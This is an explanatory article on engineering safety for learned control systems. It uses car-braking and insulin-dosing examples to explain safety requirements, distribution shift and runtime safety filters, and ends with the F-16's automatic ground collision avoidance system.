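# Keeping machine learning systems safe and useful in high-stakes settings

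## What does it mean for a learned system to be safe?

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can injure people or damage property or the environment. Aircraft controls, car brakes, ventilators and nuclear reactors are examples, and some of these systems are extremely reliable. In 2022 the fatality risk in commercial jet aviation was 0.11 per million flights, so a person who took one flight a day would go about 25,000 years, on average, before a fatal accident. The figure appears in the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), which examines the use of machine learning in such systems. In machine learning, a program's behaviour comes from data. An algorithm adjusts millions or billions of numbers inside a model until the model's outputs fit a set of examples.

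Safety engineers define risk as a combination of how often a harm occurs and how severe it is, and they consider a system safe when its risk is below a level that society tolerates. That level varies with the setting. A military aircraft may carry a risk that nobody would accept on a commercial flight. *Science of Safe AI* (2025) reports that researchers at a US National Science Foundation workshop could not settle on one concise definition of safety but agreed that it depends on context: a robot that spills water in a laboratory does less harm than one that does so in the home of someone who needs assistance.

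### States, actions and policies

The two running examples are a car that must not hit a wall and a program that recommends insulin doses to a patient with diabetes. Too much insulin can push blood sugar dangerously low.

The state of a system is the collection of variables that suffices to predict what it will do next. For the car these are its position and speed; for the patient they include blood sugar, recent meals and the insulin still active in the body. An action is whatever the system can set at each step, such as braking force or dose. The next state also depends on disturbances outside the system's control, such as a wet road or an unplanned meal. With $x$ for the state, $u$ for the action and $d$ for the disturbance, the whole process is

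$$x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k, d_k).$$

A policy is the rule, often a neural network, that picks an action from the observed state. In reinforcement learning, an algorithm finds a policy by trial and error. Each step yields a number, the reward, and the algorithm looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward. The car might receive reward for a quick journey, and the dosing program for every hour in which blood sugar stays in a healthy range.

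Most work on safe control states the safety requirement separately from the reward, because a collision penalty within the reward lets a policy trade safety for other gains. Suppose a car gains one point for each minute saved and loses 100 points for each crash. A policy that saves two minutes on every trip and crashes on one trip in 100 earns an average of one point per trip, so it beats a careful policy that saves no time and never crashes. A large enough penalty would reverse this result, but the designer would still be setting an exchange rate between minutes and crashes.

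### The failure set and the safe set

A separate requirement has to describe what must not happen. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023), a review of methods for overriding dangerous actions, uses the failure set, which contains all the states that the system must never enter. A margin function $g(x)$ that turns negative when the system has failed is a convenient way to write this set down. In *Safety with Agency* (2025), which concerns assisted motor racing, the failure set contains the states in which the car is off the track or touching another vehicle. For insulin, $g$ could be the patient's blood sugar minus a lower limit that clinicians fix in advance.

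A system that is outside the failure set now may still be unsafe, because it may no longer be able to avoid entering it. A car travelling at 20 metres per second with brakes that slow it by 8 metres per second every second needs $20^2/(2 \times 8) = 25$ metres to stop. If it is 20 metres from a wall, it has not crashed, but braking cannot prevent the crash. Insulin is similar, because a dose given an hour ago keeps lowering blood sugar and the program cannot take it back.

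A safe set contains only states from which some available sequence of actions avoids failure forever. Its defining property, controlled invariance, is that from every state in the set, at least one action keeps the system in the set at the next step. An engineer can therefore show that the system can avoid failure indefinitely by checking one step at a time.

Finding a safe set is easy if the system does not have to be useful. A parked car will not drive into a wall, and a program that never recommends insulin will not cause an overdose. Hsu and colleagues recall prototype self-driving cars that took the motorway exit because they could not certify any merge as safe. The practical problem is therefore to get the best performance that a safety requirement allows, and the result depends heavily on which requirement the designer specifies.

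### Three safety requirements

The mildest requirement in common use puts a budget on expected cost. The designer assigns a cost $c$ to undesirable states and actions and demands that the average total over a run stay below a limit $b$:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k c(x_k,u_k)\Big] \le b.$$

A learning problem with this form is called a constrained Markov decision process. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) attributes its popularity to expected cost having the same mathematical structure as expected reward, which lets algorithms built for one handle the other.

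A failure-probability requirement limits the chance that a run ever enters the failure set $F$:

$$P(x_k \in F \text{ for some } k) \le \delta.$$

The strictest requirement allows no failure within stated conditions. The designer specifies a set $D$ of disturbances, and the policy must keep the state out of $F$ at every step for every sequence of disturbances drawn from $D$.

The same policy can satisfy one of these requirements and violate another. Suppose the cost of an insulin-dosing policy is the number of minutes per night that a patient spends below the blood-sugar limit, with a budget of five minutes on average. On 99 nights out of 100, the policy keeps the patient above the limit. On the remaining night, with nothing unusual about the patient or the meals, it recommends far too much insulin and the patient spends 300 minutes below. The expected cost is $300/100 = 3$ minutes, well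 within the budget. The chance of failure is 1 percent per night, which satisfies a limit of 2 percent but violates a limit of 0.1 percent. The policy also violates the no-failure requirement. A different policy that let every patient fall below the limit for three minutes every night would have the same expected cost, though few doctors would consider the two equivalent.

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that its own method has the same limitation, since constraining expected cost does not guarantee that every run stays within the budget. The paper also offers a high-probability guarantee, but the probability is over the randomness of the learning process. With high probability, every policy selected during training meets the budget on average, but this does not bound the cost of a single run.

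If the cost counts the steps spent in the failure set, the probability of at least one failure can never exceed the expected cost. Wachi and colleagues describe how researchers use this inequality to replace a probability limit, which is hard to optimise directly, with a budget on the expected cost. The budget is more cautious than the limit it replaces. For the dosing policy above, the inequality gives an upper bound of 3 on the failure probability, which is uninformative, while the true value is 0.01. To enforce a 1 percent limit this way, the designer would have to set the budget at 0.01 minutes per night, which would rule out this policy even though it meets the limit.

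Probability limits also differ in what they cover. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) arranges safety requirements in three levels much like these, but its probabilistic level applies to each time step separately. If a policy is safe with probability 99.9 percent at every step and failures are independent, only about 37 percent of 1,000-step runs would finish without a failure. The paper also notes that real designs mix the levels. For instance, an insulin pump could have an absolute cap on the dose and a probabilistic limit on low blood sugar.

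### Safe under which conditions?

A mathematical guarantee that meets the no-failure requirement states the conditions under which a system will avoid a specified class of failures. Hsu and colleagues say that objecting to the requirement because absolute safety is impossible misinterprets it, and they are right about what the mathematics provides. The conditions are called the operational domain, or the operational design domain in much of the literature. For the car, they might be a dry road, brakes that deliver at least the assumed force, and a sensor that locates the wall to within half a metre. If the road is icy, the guarantee no longer applies, even though the proof is correct.

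The list of conditions can be long, and in *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) it includes the perception stack, the software that turns sensor readings into a description of the surroundings. If a learned camera system fails to detect a wall, even a correct braking calculation will not help. *Safety with Agency* likens the domain to a "social contract" between the operator, the public and policymakers, because it fixes where the machine has to be safe and, by omission, where no one has promised that it will be.

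The right requirement for an application depends partly on the stakes. Hsu and colleagues accept probabilistic guarantees for a robot vacuum cleaner but are wary of them for cars. They worry that many dangerous situations are rare because they are extreme, so a car could fail every time it met one and still look safe in the statistics. This argument is good where engineers can put credible bounds on the disturbances. It is weaker in medicine, where nobody can list all the ways a body may respond to a drug. *Science of Safe AI* notes that each new patient may differ from everyone in the training data, and that regulators have traditionally relied on clinical trials and statistics. A dosing system will usually have to settle for averages and probabilities, plus a few hard limits.

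### Why learned components fit badly into safety engineering

All three requirements assume that someone can describe how the components behave. In conventional safety engineering, each component has a written functional specification. Engineers list the hazards, derive requirements for the system, divide these among the components, and then check each component and the finished system against them.

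The National Academies committee explains that the specification for a learned component is its set of training examples. Designers supply pictures with pedestrians marked in them instead of writing down what makes a group of pixels a pedestrian. Such a specification is always incomplete, since no one can collect every combination of camera image and laser scan. Safety then depends on an assumption of smoothness, which means that an input between two training examples will produce an output between their labels. Learned models do not always behave this way. They may also satisfy the examples for the wrong reason. For instance, one system for telling bears from dogs relied on snow in the background as evidence of a bear.

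Rare events are a further difficulty because training normally minimises the average error, and a model can lower that average by doing better on common cases and worse on rare ones. If a pedestrian appears in one motorway image out of 10,000, a detector that misses every pedestrian loses only 0.01 percentage points of accuracy. *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (Frueh, 2025) reports on a webinar where Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist on the committee, said that machine learning researchers have generally looked at average accuracy, while safety engineers worry about the worst case.

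Even a good average holds only for data like the training data. A mismatch between the two is a distribution shift, and the National Academies committee traces it to three causes:

- The training data may cover part of the operational domain poorly. A model that learned stop signs from clear photographs will struggle with the same signs in harsh weather.
- The data may come from a simulator, often because the dangerous situations are too rare or too risky to record, and the simulator may differ from reality.
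- The mix of cases may change, so that what was rare becomes common. Hospitals meet this when a model trained on scans from a university hospital goes to work among veterans or rural patients.

The first two are, at least in principle, faults in data collection. The third can cause a model to fail even if its developers collected their data carefully, because the overall error rate may rise while the error rate on each type of case stays the same.

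Some situations appear in no data set. The committee calls a fully mapped and modelled environment a closed world. A public road is an open world, where new kinds of vehicle and obstacle turn up even inside the operational domain. A system in an open world has to detect novelty, respond cautiously, and feed the new cases into a cycle of data collection and retraining. Novelty detection is imperfect, for reasons discussed later under uncertainty, and so is recognising the edge of the operational domain. A car approved only for clear weather may need a camera to notice fog, and if the fog detector is a learned component, it will make errors too. The committee concludes that the validity of such detectors depends on assumptions that nobody can check before deployment.

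George Pappas, who chaired the committee, traces these problems to two design philosophies. Safety engineers restrict the domain until they can reach the required performance, whereas machine learning researchers want one model that works everywhere. The difference matters because a guarantee applies only within a defined domain, and training a model on whatever data happened to be available does not define that domain.

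### Ninety-seven percent and one in a billion

The National Academies committee puts the accuracy of the best image-recognition algorithm at 97.0 percent and the accepted error rate for a safety-critical system at one in a billion, or 99.9999999 percent correct. It uses these numbers to summarize the gap between the two, but they measure different things.

The 97.0 percent comes from Tan and Le (2019), in *EfficientNet*, and refers to ImageNet, a collection of photographs that researchers use to compare image classifiers. The model chooses among 1,000 categories for each photograph and is counted as correct if the right label is among its five best guesses. Its first guess was right 84.3 percent of the time. The winning entry in the 2017 ImageNet contest had already scored 97.75 percent with five guesses, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), compared with roughly 95 percent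 for a trained human, but Tan and Le left combinations of several models out of their comparison. The labels used for scoring are also unreliable. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled the test images and found about 12 percent of the original labels incorrect.

In the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator, one in a billion is the limit on the average probability per flight hour of a catastrophic failure condition, one that would kill several people and usually destroy the aeroplane. The limit applies to each such condition separately, and an aircraft can have many, so the risk for the whole aircraft may be higher. This hourly probability can't be compared directly with an error rate per photograph. Most labelling errors, such as confusing two breeds of dog, would harm nobody, but a camera taking 30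 images a second produces 108,000 images an hour, each with its own chance of error.

An error rate can't be converted into a rate of harm without knowing how many errors lead to harm, but a rough calculation suggests that the committee's point still holds. An error rate of 3 percent would give about 3,240 wrong labels an hour. If only one wrong label in a million caused a crash, there would still be about 0.003 crashes per hour, about three million times what the aviation guideline allows for one catastrophic failure condition. Cutting the error rate a thousandfold would still leave it about three thousand times too high. The study describes knowledge and practice as of the end of 2024, and image models have improved since then and will continue to. But closing the gap would take far more improvement than anything in the ImageNet record, where the winning error fell from 28.2 to 2.25 percent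 in seven years.

### Making the system safer than its parts

The committee's main inference is that engineers must build systems that reach the required failure rate even though their learned components cannot. Aviation has long worked this way. The FAA guidance requires that no single failure lead to catastrophe, so a disaster normally takes several failures together.

Redundancy is the simplest route to safety. If a camera and a radar each miss one obstacle in 100, and their errors are independent, both will miss the same obstacle only once in 10,000 cases. But errors are not always independent. Two cameras in the same fog fail together, so pairing a camera with radar is better than pairing it with a second camera. Two neural networks trained on the same data may also fail together. The guidance therefore tells manufacturers to look for common causes of failure.

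The system can also change its behavior when it is uncertain. When a car's vision software cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead, the National Academies committee would have the car slow down and move closer, which gives it more time and a better view. For the dosing program, the equivalent might be a smaller dose and another blood test. Both responses reduce performance somewhat and require the component to report its uncertainty accurately.

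Tools for making the whole system safer can act at four points:

- During training, engineers can choose data to cover the dangerous scenarios and use constrained learning to keep expected cost within a budget.
- Before release, they can test the system, prove some of its properties, estimate from past records how a policy would perform, and assemble the evidence in a safety case.
- At each decision, a safety filter can replace a dangerous action, or the system can pass the case to a person.
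- After installation, operators can watch for distribution shift, investigate incidents, and retrain and recheck the model.

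## Can a monitor stop a learned controller before it does harm?

At each control step, a safety filter checks the action a learned policy proposes before the machine carries it out. The filter uses a model to predict the state the action would lead to, and determines whether the system could still avoid failure from there. If it could, the filter lets the action through unchanged. Otherwise it alters the action or replaces it with one from a backup policy, which performs a simple manoeuvre such as braking to a stop. Some aircraft and medical devices already use filters of this kind.

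A monitor that checked only for the failure set would react too late. A car 50 metres from a wall, travelling at 20 m/s with brakes that decelerate it at 5 m/s², needs $20^2/(2 \times 5) = 40$ metres to stop, which leaves a margin of 10 metres. A monitor that predicted collisions only half a second ahead would not react until the car was 10 metres from the wall, and full braking from there would still end in a crash at about 17 m/s.

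Suppose the filter runs every half second and the policy proposes to coast. The car would cover 10 metres and have 40 left, exactly what it needs to stop. The filter allows this, but at the next check it will allow only full braking. If the policy instead proposes to accelerate at 2 m/s², then after half a second the car would be doing 21 m/s at 39.75 metres from the wall, and it would need 44.1 metres to stop. The filter rejects this action even though the car would still be far from the wall.

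Hsu and colleagues prove that this procedure works in general. Their filter approves an action only if the backup policy could keep the system safe afterwards. Whenever the backup's own action passes this test, the filter must apply an action that passes. If the system starts in a state where the backup works, each approved action leads to another such state, so the system always has a working backup, though it may never have to use it.

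The result holds for every task policy, including a badly trained one, so nobody has to specify or analyse the neural network. This is a large advantage because learned components fit poorly into conventional safety engineering. But the proof relies instead on the model, the sensors and the backup, any of which can be wrong.

### Weak brakes and poor sensors

If rain cuts the car's braking to 3 m/s², stopping from 20 m/s takes about 67 metres. At 50 metres from the wall, a filter still set to 5 m/s² calculates a margin of 10 metres, but the car is already 17 metres too close to stop. Even if the car braked at once, it would hit the wall at 10 m/s.

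The usual remedy is to design for the worst case within stated bounds. A filter that always assumed a deceleration of 3 m/s² would stop the car on both wet and dry roads, but on a dry road at 20 m/s it would start braking 67 metres from the wall, when 40 would be enough. At 50 metres it would allow no more than 17.3 m/s, although the brakes could stop the car from 22.4 m/s on a dry road. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) describes worst-case versions of all the main filters for physical machines, as well as probabilistic versions that keep the chance of failure below a chosen level. Conformal prediction is one way to set such bounds from data.

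Worst-case bounds are especially restrictive around people. A robot that has to allow for every movement a pedestrian could make may find no safe action except standing still, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem. Some filters narrow the bounds as data comes in on how a person behaves. Hsu and colleagues caution that this usually removes the guarantee of safety at all times, unless the designer makes further assumptions about human behaviour.

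Sensor errors also reduce the margin. If the car is actually travelling at 21 m/s when its sensor reads 20, it needs 4.1 metres more to stop than the filter calculates. The filter can allow for an error of known size, but not for an obstacle that the sensors miss.

Hsu and colleagues partly answer this question with a filter for a robot that moves through unmapped surroundings. The filter counts space as free only once sensors have confirmed it, and it rejects any action that would prevent the robot from stopping within that space. In their example, a car in fog with 20 metres of visible road could go no faster than 14 m/s. Newly observed free space can only add to the room for braking, so a stop that was possible stays possible. The proof assumes that obstacles do not move and that the perception software never marks occupied space as free, but a learned detector will sometimes make that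 mistake.

Other methods deal with hidden road users that may move, such as a car behind a parked van, by computing every place they could reach. These methods protect against the worst case, but again require slower driving.

### Computing the largest safe set

Even with a correct model, someone has to work out which states are safe. Reachability analysis does this directly. It treats the problem as a game in which the controller tries to avoid failure and the disturbances try to cause it. The calculation starts from the margin function $g$, which is negative in the failure set, and works backwards in time:

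$$V_k(x) = \min\Big\{g(x),\ \max_u \min_d V_{k+1}\big(f(x,u,d)\big)\Big\}.$$

The calculation converges to a value $V(x)$, which is the smallest margin the system will ever have from state $x$ under the best possible control and the worst possible disturbances. For the car on a dry road, $g$ is the distance to the wall. Full braking would stop the car 10 metres short, so $V = 10$. The states where $V$ is at least zero make up the largest possible safe set.

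During operation, the filter looks up the value of the state the proposed action would lead to. If the value is negative, the filter switches to the action with the best worst-case outcome. It overrides only actions that would immediately take the system out of the largest safe set. Hsu and colleagues show that a policy with this filter can still reach the best performance the safety requirement permits.

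The difficulty is computing $V$, which engineers usually do on a grid of states. With 100 grid points per variable, the car's distance and speed give 10,000 states, but six variables give a trillion. Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at about six continuous variables. Neural networks can approximate $V$ for larger systems, but without a guarantee. As a compromise, a trained network can suggest the backup policy while a separate calculation verifies at every step that this backup would work.

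Switching abruptly between the policy and the backup can also produce chattering, a rapid alternation between the policy's action and the filter's correction. Suppose the policy in the car always proposes to accelerate at 2 m/s². Starting from 50 metres and 20 m/s, the filter would brake fully for 1.5 seconds, until the car had slowed to 12.5 m/s. It would then allow half a second of acceleration before braking fully until the car stopped. Chattering is unpleasant and hard on the machinery, and *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters* (Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2023) warns that rapid changes of input near the boundary can themselves cause a violation.

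### Limiting how fast the margin shrinks

A control barrier function leads to gentler corrections. It is a function $h(x)$ that is positive inside a safe set and zero on its edge, and the filter requires

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha h,$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive number that the designer chooses. The margin may shrink quickly while it is large but only slowly when it is small, and it may not shrink at all once it reaches zero.

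For the car, a suitable function is the distance left over after an emergency stop, $h = d - v^2/(2b)$, where $d$ is the distance to the wall, $v$ the speed and $b$ the braking strength. With acceleration $a$, the margin changes at the rate $-v(1 + a/b)$, so the condition becomes

$$a \le b\left(\frac{\alpha h}{v} - 1\right).$$

At 50 metres and 20 m/s, $h$ is 10. With $\alpha = 1$, the acceleration may be at most −2.5 m/s², so the car must brake at half strength or more. With $\alpha = 2$, the limit is zero and the car may coast. As $h$ approaches zero, the limit approaches −5 m/s², which is full braking. Increasing $\alpha$ therefore makes the filter intervene later and brake harder.

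Among the actions that satisfy the condition, the filter picks the one closest to the policy's proposal:

$$\min_u \|u - u_{\text{policy}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha h.$$

In many machines the action enters the equations of motion linearly, which makes this optimisation a quadratic program that a computer can solve quickly enough to repeat at every control step.

The condition assumes continuous control, but a real filter acts at intervals. To cover the gaps, the proof by Hsu and colleagues requires $\alpha$ to be less than one divided by the time between checks, or less than 2 for the half-second filter. For example, at $\alpha = 2$ the car would use up its whole margin by coasting for half a second. At $\alpha = 3$ the formula would allow the car to accelerate at 2.5 m/s², and by the next check it would be 5.5 metres short of the distance it needs.

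Finding a barrier function is the hard part. The distance to the wall doesn't work as one, because it shrinks at the rate $v$, which acceleration doesn't change immediately. There is no general method for complicated robots. The value function from reachability analysis is a barrier function when it is smooth, and for the car it is the same as $h$, but computing it for larger systems runs into the grid problem again. Functions that engineers find by other means generally cover only part of the largest safe set.

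Even a valid barrier function can fail to constrain the controller in some states. When the car is parked, $v$ is zero, so the margin's rate of change is zero whatever the acceleration, and the condition rules nothing out. If the car is parked 10 centimetres from the wall, the filter will allow an acceleration of 2 m/s². The car would then hit the wall, because it would move 25 centimetres before the next check. *Preventing Inactive CBF Safety Filters Caused by Invalid Relative Degree Assumptions* (2024) traces both violations and chattering to states like this one. The paper proposes combining several barrier functions and limiting the time between checks, and it includes tests on a real quadrotor.

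Chattering can return when the filter has to work with unknown parameters, such as the strength of the brakes. *An Error-Based Safety Buffer for Safe Adaptive Control (Extended Version)* (2025) compares two methods for this situation. The first, which designs the filter for an idealised reference model and keeps the real system within a safety buffer, avoids chattering. The second applies to a wider range of problems but chatters as the system nears the boundary.

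A barrier filter can also leave a machine safe but stuck. For example, when a robot heading straight for a goal behind a round pillar reaches the pillar, the closest safe action to "straight ahead" is to stand still. Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026) explain in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* that a filter can create such resting points even when the original controller would always have reached the goal. The filter can also make the system loop endlessly or follow an unbounded path.

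One remedy is to tune the controller and the filter together, using simulated runs that penalise any failure to approach the goal. In a simulated course with five elliptical obstacles, the original controller had three stable resting points that trapped nearby paths, and one unstable point. After tuning, only unstable points remained and every sampled path reached the goal. An unstable point does little harm in practice, since a slight disturbance moves the robot off it. With a single obstacle and a linear controller, one such point is the best possible outcome, because some paths pass on the left and others on the right, and a line must divide them. The method covers only linear systems, and the experiments used a simulated point moving in a plane.

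The smallest correction may also be a poor one for the task. Suppose a drone can avoid an obstacle by changing its thrust by 1 unit or its tilt by 1.2 units. A standard filter changes the thrust because that change is smaller. But if the loss in future reward grows with the square of the change, and is five times as large for thrust as for an equal change in tilt, the relative losses are 5 for thrust and 1.44 for tilt, so tilting is better. Lin and Xu (2026), in *Curvature-Guided Safety Filters*, weight the correction by how sharply the expected future reward falls in each direction. The set of permitted actions stays the same, so the safety guarantee does too. In a quadrotor simulation, their filter lost less performance than the standard one, though it needs a good estimate of future reward to set the weights.

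### Planning an escape at every step

A predictive safety filter avoids the need to compute a large safe set in advance. At each step it searches for a complete plan that starts with an action close to the policy's proposal, stays clear of the failure set, and ends in a small set already known to be safe. For the car, this terminal set could be all positions at rest in front of the wall. With $N$ steps in the plan, the filter solves

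$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \|u_0 - u_{\text{policy}}\|^2$$

subject to $x_{i+1} = f(x_i,u_i)$, with no $x_i$ in the failure set and $x_N$ in the terminal set. It applies only $u_0$ and then plans again.

To approve coasting at 20 m/s, the filter needs a nine-step plan in which the car coasts for half a second and then brakes to a stop over four seconds. If it could plan only six steps ahead, it could not certify any speed above 15 m/s, because the car would not have time to stop within the plan. A longer planning horizon makes the filter less restrictive but lengthens the calculation. The calculation is already demanding for nonlinear systems because the optimisation may have many local solutions.

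In Wabersich and Zeilinger's *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018), if the filter finds no new plan in time, the system follows the rest of the last plan, which already leads to the terminal set.

The filter works only while the system moves as the model predicts. Engineers can plan with tighter constraints, so that the real system stays safe even if it strays from the plan by the largest expected amount. A larger error may leave the system in a state from which the filter can't find any plan that meets the constraints. *Predictive control barrier functions* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2021) adds a recovery mechanism for this case. A second optimisation penalises violations instead of forbidding them, so it always has a solution, and it steers the system back to states where the original filter works. The system may break its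 constraints during recovery, which is acceptable if the constraint is a comfort limit but much less so if it prevents a collision with a wall. The paper demonstrates the mechanism on numerical examples.

In *A Safe and Efficient Control Strategy for a Weakly Instrumented Wheeled Loader*, Roullier, Chevet and colleagues (2026) put a predictive filter on a 23-tonne construction machine. The loader has no sensors for its engaged gear or hydraulic pressures. A policy trained in simulation proposes speed and steering commands, and the filter checks them four times a second. Each plan must end with enough room for the loader to stop. To allow for model error, the designers compared predicted with measured positions in recorded drives and enlarged every obstacle by the largest gap they found.

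They first compared three versions in simulation. The standard filter, which compares only the next command with the policy's proposal, began to chatter at the first obstacle after 27 seconds and never got past it. A multi-step filter of the kind Bejarano and colleagues had proposed compares the whole plan with the commands the policy would give. It passed every obstacle and finished in 177 seconds, but strayed from the reference path by an average of 3.6 metres. The third version also penalised departures from the intended path, which cut the time to 137 seconds and the average error to 1.5 metres. However, it passed closer to the obstacles, with a minimum clearance of 1.1 metres compared with 1.6 for the second version.

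The third version then drove the real loader through a production cycle in which the reference path ran too close to the edge of a corridor. The filter kept the side of the machine about half a metre from the walls. This result is encouraging, but it comes from only one cycle. The safety proof holds only while the model error stays within the enlarged margin, and the error on new ground could exceed the largest error in past recordings. For instance, the prediction model assumes flat terrain, which is rare on construction sites.

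### Testing one backup manoeuvre

Model predictive shielding simulates one fixed backup instead of searching for a plan. The filter simulates the policy's action until the next check, followed by the backup. If the simulated system reaches the terminal set without a failure, the filter allows the action. Otherwise it applies the backup, which it verified at an earlier check. This takes little computation, but the filter can only accept the policy's action or replace it with the backup. The table shows what each filter would do with the example car at 50 metres and 20 m/s, with checks every half second.

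| Filter | Policy proposes coasting | Policy proposes accelerating at 2 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| Reachability with switching | Coasts | Brakes at 5 m/s² |
| Barrier function, $\alpha = 1$ | Brakes at 2.5 m/s² | Brakes at 2.5 m/s² |
| Barrier function, $\alpha = 2$ | Coasts | Coasts |
| Predictive filter | Coasts | Coasts |
| Model predictive shielding | Coasts | Brakes at 5 m/s² |

A filter that relies on a fixed backup can also intervene unnecessarily, because it checks whether the backup manoeuvre is safe and not whether the policy's own course is. Suppose the backup is for the car to pull over to the hard shoulder, and a lorry is coming up in the lane between them. At one check the car can still cross in front of the lorry, but half a second later it could not. Model predictive shielding pulls over at this last opportunity, even if the car's own lane is empty and it could drive on until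 the lorry has passed.

*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares three designs for handling this problem. One is model predictive shielding. Another is the backup control barrier function, which uses the smallest margin along the simulated backup as its barrier function and corrects the action through a quadratic program. The third, gatekeeper, simulates following the policy for many durations before switching to the backup, and searches for the longest safe one. In the lorry example, it would find that the car can stay in its lane for several seconds before pulling over.

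The comparison is between the sets of states in which each filter leaves the policy's action unchanged. Gatekeeper leaves the action unchanged in every state where model predictive shielding does, because one check interval is among the durations gatekeeper tries. Kim and colleagues prove a similar result for the backup barrier function, except possibly at the edge of the region where that filter is inactive.

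They also ran simulations with five random starts per scenario. In the first scenario, a robot had to get down a narrow hallway while an obstacle as wide as the hallway swept through at twice the robot's top speed. The robot's backup was to retreat into a side pocket. In the second, a car drove in an empty lane beside a moving vehicle. The car's model had eight variables, too many for a reachability grid.

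| Filter | Steps left unaltered, hallway | Reached the goal, hallway | Steps left unaltered, highway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup barrier function | 28.8% | No | 60.8% |
| Model predictive shielding | 55.3% | No | 67.5% |
| gatekeeper | 87.5% | Yes | 100% |

In the hallway, the first two filters sent the robot back to the pocket whenever the obstacle approached, so it stayed safe but never reached its destination. With gatekeeper, the robot returned to the pocket once, then left when the filter found a later time at which switching to the backup would work. Gatekeeper's search took about 11 milliseconds per step, compared with 1.3 for model predictive shielding, but running the simulations in parallel removed the difference.

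These results make a good case for gatekeeper where predictions are reliable. Two scenarios are a small sample, and Dimitra Panagou, who co-wrote the review, also helped to develop gatekeeper, but the proofs don't depend on either fact. The length of the prediction is a larger concern. In the hallway, gatekeeper looked up to 10 seconds ahead along the policy's course and then 12 seconds along the backup. While following the policy's course, the car or robot may have no backup that would work immediately. If another vehicle does something unexpected in that time, model predictive shielding might already have pulled over, while gatekeeper has passed up the chance. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that all three designs depend on an accurate model and a good backup, and that gatekeeper loses most of its advantage if its search horizon is too short.

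### Shields for finite models

When a model has finitely many states and actions, a computer can classify every state in advance. The resulting filter is called a shield. In *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2024) illustrate the method with a delivery drone on a grid where some cells contain buildings. The drone chooses a direction, but the wind may push it off course. To get an absolute guarantee, they treat the wind as an opponent that always makes the worst move for the drone.

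The algorithm first marks the building cells as dangerous. It then adds every cell from which the wind can force the drone into a dangerous cell, whatever direction the drone takes. It repeats this step until no more cells qualify. The remaining cells are the safe set, and the shield permits only actions that keep the drone there under any wind. The running time is proportional to the size of the model.

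The example car would fit into such a model. If distances run from 0 to 100 metres and speeds from 0 to 30 m/s, both in whole numbers, there are 3,131 states, though the designer would have to round cautiously for the result to hold on a real road. Adding variables multiplies the number of states, as in reachability analysis. Designers can often leave out variables that do not affect safety, such as the drone's destination. The best current methods handle billions of states, but Koenighofer and colleagues expect real applications to need far more.

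A shield can either give the policy a list of safe actions to choose from or replace an unsafe action after the policy chooses it. The second method is easier to add to an existing system, but it can interfere with training, because the reward may result from an action the policy did not choose.

An absolute guarantee is sometimes out of reach. If the wind can always blow the drone into a building, no action is safe and no shield exists. Koenighofer and colleagues then use probabilities. Let $p_h(s)$ be the lowest achievable probability of failure within $h$ steps from state $s$. It equals 1 in failure states, and elsewhere

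$$p_h(s) = \min_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, p_{h-1}(s'),$$

with $p_0(s) = 0$. The shield permits an action if the lowest achievable risk after taking it is below a threshold. In a simulation where the wind had a 5 percent chance of displacing the drone in each cell, a threshold of zero sent the drone on a long detour around a building. Thresholds of 3 and 5 percent let it fly between the buildings, slightly farther from the walls than an unshielded drone, and it earned more reward.

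However, the threshold does not limit the risk of a whole flight. The shield evaluates each action as if the drone will act as safely as possible afterward, but it can then allow another risky action at the next step. If each risky action carries a 10 percent chance of a crash, a shield with a 10 percent threshold could allow four in a row, for a total risk of about 34 percent. To limit the total, the shield would have to track the risks already taken, which makes it harder to compute and more restrictive. A designer who needs a limit for the whole flight therefore has to calculate or test the risk of the policy and shield together.

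## Where are safety filters already in use?

Safety filters already run in fighter jets, insulin pumps and industrial cooling plants. Most of them correct commands from a person or a conventional controller, and only a few have been used to correct a learned policy.

### The F-16's automatic pull-up

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, filters a human pilot's commands. Fighter pilots can black out in hard turns, become disoriented or fixate on a target, and then fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground. Such crashes cause 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS*, a page by Lockheed Martin, which developed the system with NASA and the Air Force Research Laboratory.

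The method resembles model predictive shielding with a single fixed backup manoeuvre. The software uses navigation data, a model of the aircraft's performance and a stored terrain map to predict whether the jet can still clear the ground. According to Edwards Air Force Base, when the predicted path touches the terrain profile, the autopilot rolls the jet upright and pulls up at a nominal 5 g until the jet is clear of the terrain. The pilot can override the manoeuvre.

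In one rescue of a student pilot, which the military aviation site Fighter Sweep describes, the recovery began at 8,760 feet and 652 knots, or 335 metres per second. A rough calculation shows how much room such a recovery needs. If a jet dives at an angle $\gamma$ and speed $v$, and the pull-up bends its path with a constant acceleration $a$, it loses a height of

$$\Delta h = \frac{v^2(1-\cos\gamma)}{a}.$$

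Part of a 5-g pull offsets gravity, which leaves about 4 g to curve the jet's path upward. Pulling out of a 45-degree dive at 335 m/s, the jet loses about 840 metres of altitude. It loses another 237 metres for each second it spends rolling upright before the pull.

An engineer could add a few seconds of margin, but then the system would also activate during low flying that a conscious pilot had under control. An introduction to the system by the FAA VAIL Project describes two design rules that settle this conflict, though both allow some crashes to happen. The first, "Do No Harm", requires that Auto GCAS never make safety worse. For example, if the software cannot verify the reading from its orientation sensors, it switches itself off, because a pull in the wrong direction could cause a crash. The second, "Do Not Interfere", forbids nuisance activations, so the system must stay inactive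 unless a collision is imminent.

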